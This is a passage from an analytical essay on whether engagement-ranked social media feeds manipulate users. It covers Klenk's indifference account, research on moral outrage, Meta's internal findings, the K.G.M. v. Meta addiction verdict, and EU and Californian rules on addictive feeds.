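Some psychologists explain sharing in a similar way. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes a model in which people share moralized, emotional posts to reinforce their group identity, such posts attract attention, and likes and algorithms amplify both tendencies. It cites an earlier analysis of Twitter debates, which found that each word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected number of retweets by about 20%. That figure doesn't separate people who were signalling loyalty from people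 who were persuaded.

### The defence that the platform only passes things on

A postman who delivers a letter in which a father tries to make his daughter feel guilty hasn't manipulated her, and nobody expects him to open the letter first. A platform can say that it is in the same position, since other people wrote what it delivers. (Whether a statute protects it from lawsuits over their posts is a separate question.)

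The comparison with a postman works for a chronological feed. An engagement-ranked feed is more like a postman who opens all the letters, holds most of them back, and delivers the one most likely to keep the recipient standing at the door. Klenk borrows a game model from Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman in which the software's move may include the layout, order and timing as well as the choice of item.

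The feed's selection still influences a user when every post is true and every author sincere. Imagine that people in her town write 300 posts in a month, and that six of them, or 2%, report burglaries. Burglary posts draw replies, so all six are among the twenty posts the feed shows her. They make up 30% of what she reads about her town, and she starts to think it has become dangerous. None of the six authors misled her or decided how many burglaries she would read about. Similarly, Alice's friends and the ticket seller supplied the photos and the advertisement, but only Sharely put them together.

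The platform chose the six posts to hold the user's attention, so on Klenk's view it is manipulative in getting her to read them. But her fear is a side effect, so a critic who says the platform manipulated her into being afraid needs a further argument. The defence also keeps some force when a post contains a lie, because the author told it, not the company.

Another version of the defence is that a platform is a neutral tool, and only the people who use it can do wrong with it. Klenk compares this to the American gun lobby's claim that people, not guns, kill people. He replies that guns surely contribute to the high murder rate in the United States, though they intend nothing, because an object can make some actions more likely than others. This shows that a tool can contribute to harm, but not that it manipulates. But the neutral-tool defence also implies that people on a platform post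 roughly what they would have posted anyway, and we can check that.

### How creators respond to feedback

The best-known evidence against this comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021), which draws on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane in 2017. A classifier trained on 26,000 labelled tweets identified those that expressed moral outrage.

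The researchers then checked whether the likes and shares someone received for outrage on one day predicted how much outrage they expressed the next, allowing for how often they tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. When feedback for outrage doubled, people expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. This effect is small, but it was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already adapted. In two experiments with 240 people in a simulated Twitter environment, approval also led to more outrage.

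Brady and colleagues also found that users' outrage depended on what was normal in their network, as well as on their own preferences. Users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, responded less to likes and shares.

Users may be adapting to a norm that is harsher than the real one. Brady, Luo and colleagues, in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked people on Twitter how outraged they had felt when they posted, and compared their answers with the judgements of others who read the posts. Readers consistently saw more outrage than the posters reported. Someone who learns from the feed how angry people usually are could therefore end up writing angrier posts than most people's feelings would warrant.

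Molly Crockett, the senior author of the 2021 study, calls the amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model" in the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*. The study supports a weaker claim, because the likes and shares came from other users and the researchers didn't compare feeds with different rankings. A ranker could strengthen the effect by giving angry posts a larger audience. Milli and her colleagues found that Twitter's engagement feed picked angrier tweets than the chronological one, which suggests this is possible, but neither team followed the same creators under two rankers.

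*Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and polarization, also holds that engagement gives people an incentive to express themselves in extreme ways. But it notes that the literature's claim that platform incentives reshape expression is still too imprecise to simulate and test. So the research makes it plausible that likes changed what the woman with the river page posts, but it doesn't show how much of the change is due to the ranker.

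### Feeds in which the platform makes the video

In September 2025 Meta added Vibes, a feed made up entirely of AI-generated clips, to its AI app. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a competing app, Sora, on 30 September, but OpenAI had withdrawn the app by 26 April 2026. Meanwhile, Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App* (2026).

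These feeds weaken the defence but don't remove it, because other users are still involved. Punto Informatico's *Vibes di Meta diventa app indipendente, il social di video AI* explains that people make a Vibes clip by typing a description or remixing a clip from the feed, and then post it. If a man types "a river bursting into a high street at night", Meta can fairly say the idea was his. But Meta's model determined how fast the water moves and how frightened the people look, and those details may be what holds viewers.

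On Klenk's account, it then matters why the model produces particular details. If engineers trained it to follow descriptions faithfully, the man's request explains the clip. If they tuned it towards whatever people watch longest, the expected effect on viewers explains part of the clip, and the company is indifferent to users' reasons both in making the video and in ranking it. Saying that Meta does this would require evidence about how it trains the model.

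A platform could instead generate clips itself for each user, based on what she has watched before. It could not then defend itself by saying that it only passes on other people's speech.

The platform would also no longer be limited to what people have made. The software could produce a version of the outrage clip with a nastier argument, raising the chance of a reply from 0.20 to 0.30 and the score from 1.90 to 2.40, and then try further versions. The user could then object to everything in the clip as well as to its place in her feed.

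The platform's other defences don't depend on who made the video. A user who asks for something funny has as much reason to watch a generated clip of a cat driving a tram as a filmed joke. If she asks how to lay sandbags and the platform generates a demonstration, the company isn't manipulating her. Viewers of Vibes can also know that nothing in it was filmed. That protection is weaker on Instagram and Facebook, where users can post the same clips as Stories or Reels and people may see them among real footage.

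### Sharing responsibility

When several parties contribute to a result, each can try to reduce its own blame by pointing to the others. This works only if there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. If two people separately lie to the user about the river, each is fully responsible for their own lie. Likewise, the stranger is responsible for how he edited the clip and the company for its reasons for putting the clip first, and neither is less responsible because of what the other did.

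Cases are harder when nobody aimed at the result, as with the user's fear of burglary. In the 2022 chapter, Klenk argues that there can be manipulated people without manipulators, because the injustice that explains their behaviour needn't have an author. He concedes that this opens a responsibility gap, in which we may find no satisfactory answer about whom to blame. But he adds that the people who invent and deploy a technology still have to answer for it, just as officers have to answer for what their soldiers do, whether or not we can hold the soldiers responsible. He also thinks we should concentrate on who has a responsibility to prevent such manipulation in future.

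Whether the burglary feed is a case of this kind depends on whether it did the user an injustice. Klenk's example of a recommender doesn't settle that, because he supposes that people are entitled to the truth and that recommenders make them more likely to believe falsehoods, whereas all six burglary posts were true. The critic would have to make the stronger claim that she was entitled to a fair sample of the news about her town.

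The parties have different tasks from here on. The woman with the river page can ask whether her readers learn anything from a photograph of the cattle, and post one of the bridge if they don't. "Someone else would have posted it" is no better an excuse for her than for the stranger. But if she stops, the formula will promote the next page with drowned animals, so her restraint does little for the people scrolling. The company can change the formula for every page at once, and photographs of the cattle would then bring her fewer readers.

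## When does a platform's knowledge of harm turn indifference into recklessness?

The company can change the formula for every page at once and is best placed to find out how the formula affects people. Klenk's charge of indifference doesn't depend on what the company finds, but critics who call platforms reckless usually mean that people at the company learned of a danger to users and carried on.

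### Three faults

The best-known American definition of recklessness is in the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on. Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and in doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A negligent person should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. Civil courts set a lower bar for negligence and ask only whether someone took reasonable care.

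Negligence and recklessness both concern danger, whereas Klenk's indifference concerns whether a method of influence shows people their reasons. A company can therefore be indifferent without committing either of the other faults. Suppose that in its first year the company with the invented three-term formula gives no thought to users' reasons, has no sign that anyone is coming to harm, and has no particular cause to look for one. On Klenk's view its feed is manipulative, but the company is neither negligent nor reckless.

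In the second year, doctors publish several good studies suggesting that feeds like this one keep some teenagers awake until two in the morning. Any competent safety team would read them, but nobody at the company does, so the company is now negligent as well. In the third year, one of its own researchers finds the same pattern in its logs and tells the head of product that a page break after eleven at night would probably help. The head of product believes her but keeps the endless page because the break would cut viewing time by 1%. That decision is very likely reckless. Klenk's verdict on the ranking stays the same throughout, because the formula and the motive behind it do not change.

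Someone can also be reckless without being indifferent to reasons. Suppose an editor leads her site with footage of last year's drownings because nothing else shows so clearly how fast the river rises. Her staff have told her that the footage will badly distress the bereaved families, and the gauge reading would have shown the danger nearly as well. She chose the footage to show people why they should move, so she isn't manipulating them, but she is knowingly taking an avoidable risk with some of them.

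Graff accuses the company of negligence on the ground that it "either knew or should have known" of the risk to its users. Either is enough for his purpose of showing that the influence is wrong. But a company that knew deserves much more blame than one that only should have known, and a court may add punitive damages only if the company knew.

### What a company has to know

A driver can be reckless without knowing whom he might hit. Similarly, a company can be reckless towards a teenager it has never heard of, provided it knows that its product is dangerous to teenagers who use it in the way teenagers usually do. But the knowledge has to be about the right group and the right harm. For example, evidence that adults regret spending an hour on the app doesn't show that it keeps fourteen-year-olds awake.

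Nor does the company have to be sure. The Model Penal Code has a separate category, acting knowingly, for people who are practically certain of the result, and recklessness requires only awareness of a substantial risk. Suppose the researcher's finding has an even chance of being right. If it is right, the endless page costs 3% of the app's two million teenage users an hour's sleep on most nights. The expected number of teenagers affected is

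0.5 × 0.03 × 2,000,000 = 30,000

Halving the number to account for doubt about the finding still leaves a large number, so "the science isn't settled" is at best a partial answer.

Whether the risk is justified depends on how burdensome it would be to reduce. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a rule for negligence: failing to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Nobody can put an exact value on sleep, but the rule explains why ignoring a risk looks so much worse when the remedy is easy. If the only way to protect the 30,000 were to close an app that two million teenagers mostly enjoy, leaving it open might be reasonable. A page break after eleven is a much smaller burden. For recklessness, somebody must also have understood roughly how the burden compared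 with the expected harm.

It can be hard to identify who at a platform consciously disregarded a risk. A harm that only the organization as a whole could have foreseen may be enough for negligence, but recklessness requires a person who was aware of the risk. A junior analyst who writes a worried memo usually has no power to change the product, and an executive who never gets the memo hasn't disregarded it. When a plaintiff seeks punitive damages against a corporation, California courts look at what its officers, directors and managing agents knew and did. An executive who avoids such memos because he suspects what is in them is still disregarding the risk, since he must already be aware of it to want to avoid reading about it.

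### Parker's remark and Facebook's weights

Critics often start with Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who said in 2017 that the people who built applications like Facebook had asked, "how do we consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". This is good evidence of their aim but weaker evidence that anyone knew of harm, because in the same interview he said that God only knew what the product was doing to children's brains. He also left the presidency in 2005, four years before Facebook introduced the like button, so he can't tell us what the company learned later.

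In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published a series based on documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. It reported that the new ranking gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. Mark Zuckerberg said at the time of the change that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook and to get more out of it. So the change may have begun as an attempt to show people what they had reason to see, although the Journal reported that falling engagement also worried the company.

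Facebook's own researchers then found that the new weights rewarded outrage and that publishers and political parties were changing their posts in response. One proposed remedy was to stop boosting posts that the model expected people to reshare in long chains. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg accepted this for posts about politics and health in 2020 but, according to an internal note, would not extend it if that meant a material loss of the interactions the company was counting.

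Facebook answered that it had acted on the research, and that partisan division in America began decades before its ranking formula. Both points have some merit. The Washington Post reported that the company gradually reduced the weight of the angry reaction, reaching zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before. This supports Facebook's claim that it acted on the research, but it also means the company could have removed the risk earlier without reducing user activity.

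Facebook's staff had established mainly that posts were getting angrier and less reliable. They had much less evidence of lasting harm to readers, and later experiments have found little or no effect on polarization. The charge of recklessness is therefore only moderately strong here. The charge of indifference is stronger, because a company that rejects a remedy to protect its engagement numbers fails even Klenk's relaxed test.

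### What Meta knew about compulsive use

Another Journal article in the series concerned Instagram, which Facebook (now Meta) owns. Staff had written on a 2019 slide that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, that some of the research relied on as few as 40 teenagers, and that on eleven of twelve topics, struggling girls were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. The reply corrects a common misreading of the slide, but the twelfth topic was body image, and a company should worry first about girls who already feel bad about their bodies.

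The fullest public collection of Meta's internal documents on compulsive use comes from a federal lawsuit by the attorneys general of 29 states. In *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quotes an employee who wrote that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to raise engagement. Another worried that "driving sessions", meaning getting people to open the app more often, gave Meta an incentive to make it more addictive. A third wrote that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, "doesn't want to hear it".

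These are the opinions of individual employees, some of whom may have been exaggerating to get a manager's attention. Other evidence is harder to dismiss. In 2019, staff emailed Zuckerberg research on problematic use, which Meta's documents define as a reported lack of control that people think is affecting their lives badly. When a lawyer asked him in a deposition whether Meta knew this was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, he answered "Yes".

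In a 2023 presentation, Instagram staff reported that 56% of the teenagers they surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. The staff called problematic use "a driver of churn", the industry's term for losing customers. Kleinberg and his colleagues' model predicts this. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to do something about compulsive use, at least for users close to leaving, but less reason to help those who were unhappy and stayed.

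Meta has publicly denied that its products are addictive. It argued in court that these denials weren't false, because neither of the two standard manuals of mental disorders lists social media addiction. It also argued that the science was at best uncertain and that nothing showed its executives knew otherwise. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not think the missing diagnosis settled the matter, since the American manual dates from 2013 and Meta's denials hadn't mentioned a diagnosis. But she had to read the evidence in the states' favour at that stage, and she decided only that a jury could reasonably side with them. Meta settled in August, several days into the trial, before the jury reached a verdict.

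A company can also defend itself by saying that it acted on what it knew. In September 2024 Instagram began moving teenagers into accounts that mute notifications overnight and remind them to leave the app after an hour. The change counts in Meta's favour from that date, but for earlier years it mainly shows that such precautions were possible.

### K.G.M. v. Meta

The first jury to decide a case of this kind sat in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, called K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley in news reports, was 20 at the time of the verdict. According to The Washington Times (2026), she testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that recommendations, beauty filters and push notifications had led to anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. She sued in 2023. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial began in late January 2026,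 leaving Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, as the defendants.

Her two main claims were that the companies had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and that they had failed to warn users of the danger. Her lawyers concentrated on design because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl told jurors they could hold the companies liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was part of the platform's design or operation. The features at issue included infinite scroll on Instagram and autoplay on YouTube, according to a critical commentary from the think tank AEI.

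Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, relied on the companies' own records as evidence of what they knew. In his opening statement, the Associated Press reported, he showed jurors internal Google documents that compared some products to a casino and a message in which a Meta employee likened Instagram to a drug. He also described Project Myst, a Meta survey of about a thousand teenagers and their parents. He said it found that children who had been through trauma or stress were especially prone to compulsive use, and that parental controls made little difference.

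The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that Zuckerberg asked in his testimony why people would keep using a product that wasn't giving them a good experience. This is the argument from revealed preference again, and it is weakest when the user is a child who says she couldn't stop.

The companies mainly contested causation. Meta's lawyers blamed the plaintiff's distress on strife at home, difficulties at school and bullying, and both companies stressed that her therapists' records didn't show an addiction to social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial*. The defence also questioned whether social media addiction is a valid concept and pointed to alleged verbal and physical abuse by her parents, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). Google added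 that YouTube is a streaming platform, not social media.

The jurors had to decide whether negligence was "a substantial factor" in the harm, not the only one, so other causes could have defeated her case only if the apps played no substantial part. The evidence about her home life also helps the companies less on what they knew than on what caused the harm. If Lanier described Project Myst fairly, Meta had reason to think that children with troubles at home were most at risk.

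### The verdict and what followed

The jury reached its verdict on 25 March 2026, its ninth day of deliberation. A New Mexico jury had found against Meta in a separate case the day before. The Los Angeles jurors answered yes to all seven questions on each of the Los Angeles Superior Court's two forms, *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). They split 10 to 2 on the negligence questions, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. A civil verdict in California needs nine of the twelve jurors.

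| | Meta | Google (YouTube) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Both | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The totals and the split come from CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

The jury had to decide whether each company knew or should "reasonably have known" that its platform was dangerous to minors. A juror who thought that Meta's managers didn't know, but should have, would also have answered yes. Those seven answers therefore establish negligence and a failure to warn, but not recklessness. Many reports, including the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, nevertheless said that the jury found the companies "knew"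 of the danger.

Another form, the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, provides evidence of something worse. The jury found by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual "more likely than not", that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". California's civil code defines malice to include despicable conduct done with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. That is close to the Model Penal Code's recklessness, and arguably more demanding. But the form put all three words into one question, so we can't tell which the jurors had in mind. A juror might have been thinking of fraud, which covers deliberately concealing an important fact.

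The companies asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the plaintiff's side, quotes her as finding substantial evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard" by Meta for the rights and safety of minors. It quotes a milder finding about Google, that there was substantial evidence "suggesting" YouTube had put its profits above safety concerns about minors. She was deciding whether the jury had enough evidence for its conclusions, and a different jury might have drawn others from the same evidence.

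Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta says the plaintiff's legal theory improperly gets around Section 230 and the First Amendment. The next test cases in the Los Angeles series have ended in settlements or withdrawn claims, as The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports. By early November, K.G.M.'s was still the only case in the series in which a jury had weighed what the companies knew.

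### Negligent design and manipulation

The jurors answered no questions about manipulation. A manufacturer can be negligent in designing a ladder with a loose rung, and reckless in selling it, without influencing the buyer's decisions. The jurors also didn't have to decide whether the companies meant their platforms to be addictive, although some headlines gave that impression.

The trial also avoided the ranking of posts, which Klenk's argument about newsfeeds concerns most directly. Kuhl repeatedly instructed the jury not to consider content, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. K.G.M. did blame recommendations, but the ruling rests on harm from design features regardless of what she watched, so it has more to do with endless scrolling than with ranking.

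The claim about warnings comes closer, since a notice that many teenagers find the app hard to put down would have given K.G.M. or her parents a reason to limit it. The jury found that Meta and YouTube should have warned of a danger that users wouldn't recognize. Withholding a reason isn't necessarily manipulation, because a company may not have thought of giving it. If it gave no warning because one would have cut viewing, Klenk's second condition is easier to meet. As in Marianne's case, though, telling users wouldn't clear the product of manipulation on his account.

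The strongest support for the charge is in Kuhl's description of the evidence. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her as writing that YouTube used features that "would maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction". If YouTube used them for that purpose, they are manipulative on Klenk's account, and also on Pepp and her colleagues' account if they kept K.G.M. watching against her better judgement. The companies' appeals depend partly on whether the law protects such choices. If they win on that ground, the verdict will be overturned, but the evidence about why they made those choices will be no weaker.

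## How does the law treat feeds designed to hold attention?

Most laws that apply to feeds, like those in K.G.M.'s case, don't require proof of manipulation. A plaintiff or regulator usually has to prove that the feed harmed people, that the company handled a risk badly, or simply that the feed works in a way the law forbids. On Klenk's account, whether a feed is manipulative depends on why the company chose this way of influencing its users, and that is rarely part of the legal case.

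| Rule | What someone has to prove | Does intention matter? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, deceptive interfaces | The interface deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise seriously impairs their free and informed choice | No, the effect is enough |
| EU Digital Services Act, systemic risk | The company didn't properly assess a risk, or didn't take reasonable steps to reduce it | No |
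| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | A manipulative technique distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Either an objective or an effect will do |
| California's and New York's laws on addictive feeds | The feed uses information about a minor to choose posts, without a parent's consent | No, and neither does the effect |
| New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act | Knowingly misleading statements, or conduct that takes grossly unfair advantage of people | Yes, and the heaviest penalties require wilfulness |
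| Public nuisance | The product contributes substantially to a harm to the public | Not in the way the New Mexico judge applied it to Meta |
| Negligent design | Lack of reasonable care, which was a substantial factor in someone's injury | No |

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to nearly all online platforms since February 2024. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

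Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act doesn't define "manipulate", but its preamble describes dark patterns as impairing people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a regulator doesn't have to prove intent. However, the article excludes practices that EU consumer law or data-protection law already covers, and the European Commission's guidance on consumer law treats continuing to scroll through a feed as a decision protected by that law. Much of the way feeds influence users may therefore fall outside Article 25.

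Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms of service which criteria matter most in their recommenders, and why. Like X's published weights, such an explanation doesn't answer Klenk's charge of indifference to users' reasons.

Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A company can comply with a newest-first feed, or by ranking posts by the engagement it expects from the average user, which might put the outrage clip first for everybody. The second version would still be manipulative on Klenk's account, as the editor who follows her traffic dashboard is. Either way, a user who never looks for the option keeps the profiled feed.

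Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA have mattered most for attention-holding feeds. They oblige the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. A company can break these rules even if no one proves that it harmed a particular user. In this respect the rules are close to Graff's autonomy risk view, though they are about harm to health, safety and rights rather than whether people run their own lives.

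### The Commission's findings on TikTok

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. Two years later, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it published its preliminary view that the app's design was addictive, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender.

The Commission's case has two parts, one for each duty. First, it thinks TikTok didn't adequately assess how these features could harm people, and ignored signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Second, it thinks TikTok's remedies don't work, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parental controls take time and skill to set up. The Commission suggested that TikTok gradually disable infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including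 at night, and adapt its recommender.

The Commission relies on research indicating that such features put people on "autopilot" and may weaken self-control. The evidence is mixed, as the experiments on feeds and interface features show. But uncertainty is a weaker defence here than in a lawsuit over one person's injury, because the company has a duty to investigate the risk. If TikTok had records of children scrolling at two in the morning and left them out of its assessment, it would have failed in that duty even if the scrolling turned out to be harmless.

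On 6 November 2026 the Commission moved from how TikTok holds users' attention to what its ranking shows them. *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (Report, 2026) describes the Commission's findings on the "rabbit hole effect". When someone keeps watching or liking videos about weight loss, TikTok's system treats this as interest and recommends more of them. The Commission says that repeated exposure can make people sadder or more anxious and can worsen existing eating disorders. It found TikTok's efforts to vary the feed too weak. It also found that pressing "not interested" may not change much, because the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to requests to see less.

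This comes closer to the charge of indifference than anything in the February findings. A user who presses "not interested" has told the company something about her reasons, and if the Commission is right, the ranker gives priority to her viewing time instead. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, test its algorithm regularly, and stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations. Unlike a page break, removing that signal would change how videos are ranked.

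TikTok rejected both sets of findings. It called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Gizmodo's *EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law*. NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic 'Rabbit Holes'* reports that in November it accused the Commission of distorting how its platform works. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can answer them or offer changes before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

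### The AI Act and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's AI Act is the one law here that bans manipulation by name and describes it at length. Its definition of an AI system includes software that works out from its inputs how to produce recommendations, so it covers a ranking model trained on clicks. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques if four things are true:

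- the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour;
- it does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The drafters seem to have taken something from each side of the philosophers' dispute. "Purposefully" suggests a schemer like Noggle's, while "or the effect" allows for a system that distorts behaviour without anyone wanting it to. According to the preamble, the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm. The Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, add that a system may use manipulative techniques that no person designed, such as ones it learned in training. Klenk's appeal to function and Pepp and her colleagues' argument about the Instagram engineer lead to a similar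 conclusion.

The guidelines also separate manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people relevant and accurate information. This is similar to Klenk's idea of revealing reasons. But the guidelines use this standard to mark what is allowed, and influence that isn't persuasion is illegal only if it also meets the other tests.

Most feeds would probably escape the ban because it requires significant harm. A user may regret an hour of outrage clips, but a regulator would struggle to call that significant harm. A recommender that made a girl's eating disorder worse could meet the requirement. The regulator would then have to show that the ranking impaired her ability to decide, which is more than the DSA requires for the same videos. The ban is easier to apply to products that exploit children, because a separate clause prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities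 due to age. One example in the guidelines is a game that studies each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would deal with dark patterns and addictive design more directly. It held a public consultation in 2025, and Daher (2026), in *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*, still described the law as upcoming in February 2026. Depending on its wording, a rule against "addictive design" could require proof of addiction or ban listed features without requiring any proof of harm.

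### What counts as an addictive feed

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024 (SB 976) bars companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the act's definition in its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A feed is addictive if it selects or prioritizes posts by users even partly on the basis of information about the viewer or the viewer's device, whether or not the viewer is shown to have trouble putting it down.

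The statute exempts feeds that respond to a search, posts by creators whose posts the user has expressly requested, and the next item in a creator's series if it doesn't play automatically. Parents must also be able to limit a child's time on an addictive feed, with a default of one hour a day, and to switch the child to a feed that uses no information about the child except age.

New York passed a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, in the same year. Its definition of an addictive feed is almost the same, and it also bans notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without parental consent. The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules she proposed in September 2025.

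Both definitions depend on the data a feed uses, not its objective, so they don't match the feeds the indifference view condemns. Suppose an app knows a fifteen-year-old's address and puts the flood warning at the top because her street is at risk. The app has used information about her to prioritize a post, so it seems to be providing an addictive feed unless she asked for such warnings or follows the neighbour who posted it. Another app ranks posts by the replies it expects from the average user and shows every child the outrage clip first. It uses no information about the individual child, so its feed isn't addictive under either law.

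A legislator could defend regulating feeds by the data they use rather than by the company's aims. Hardly any platform personalizes its feed to warn teenagers about dangers such as rivers, and an inspector can check which data a feed uses much more easily than why the company uses them. A rule based on aims would also give companies a reason to claim better aims than they have. But a rule based on data will sometimes forbid a helpful feed and permit a manipulative one.

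### A mirror and not a message

Meta, TikTok and Google asked the court to block the rules on personalized feeds while their lawsuits continued. They relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, and on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' ability to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court treated such moderation as expression, much like a newspaper's choice of what to print. But the majority said it wasn't dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

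Judge Edward Davila refused the companies' request on 5 August 2026. Each had argued that its feed conveys a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila replied that a ranking score, not the companies, determines what is interesting. An expert for Meta had described how the system combines predictions from models called p(like), p(comment) and p(video completion) into this score. Davila called a feed made this way "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

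Davila gave the example of a user who sees cat videos. The feed shows them because she has finished similar ones, not because anyone at the company has decided that cats are good. When a company bans hate speech, by contrast, people there have judged it to be bad and written a rule against it. He accepted that such a ban is expression, and SB 976 doesn't restrict it.

The companies also argued that their employees had made expressive choices, such as maximizing engagement, and that nobody can separate moderation from personalization. Davila thought he could, because moderation first determines which posts may appear and ranking then sorts the rest. He also thought the companies hadn't shown that choosing to maximize engagement conveyed a message.

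Davila's division doesn't fit everything that platforms do. If Facebook's staff cut the weight of the angry reaction because they thought angry posts were bad for readers, they made a value judgement in the ranking score, not in deciding which posts to allow. The same goes for any weight that an engineer sets partly by judging what is worth showing. Davila's description fits the invented three-term formula better than a feed whose weights partly reflect somebody's view of good and bad content. He acknowledged that further evidence could lead to a different result.

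### How close the ruling comes to the indifference view

Parts of the order describe something close to Klenk's two conditions. Davila writes that the companies let an algorithm determine what is interesting, "divorced from any understanding of the underlying content". He quotes a brief by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and a group of legal scholars, who say that the ranking choices "are designed to evaluate users, not messages". The companies also told the court that people had chosen engagement as the goal. So the influence is purposeful, and a forecast of behaviour explains each video's place in the feed.

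But Davila was deciding whether a feed is expression, not whether it is manipulative. The editor who frightens voters with a crime story is manipulative, yet the First Amendment fully protects him. Davila notes that a newest-first feed carries no message, and on Klenk's account such a feed usually manipulates nobody. A company can therefore lose this case without having manipulated anyone, and it could win on appeal with a feed that Klenk would still condemn.

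Calling a feed a "mirror" also fits poorly with a charge of manipulation, because a mirror shows people what is already there. In an earlier appeal over the same law, in September 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, similarly contrasted feeds that express a platform's message with feeds that reflect users' "revealed preferences". That phrase rests on the assumption that users want what they click on. The evidence on engagement puts that assumption in doubt and suggests that feeds give a distorted picture of what users want.

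California told Davila that feeds are passive, and it told the Ninth Circuit in October that they are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). The state needs both claims, and they are compatible, since a slot machine expresses no opinion and can still ruin people. But a company that only reflected its users' wishes would have a good answer to the charge of manipulation, so the state's critics can fairly ask how a passive feed could be addictive.

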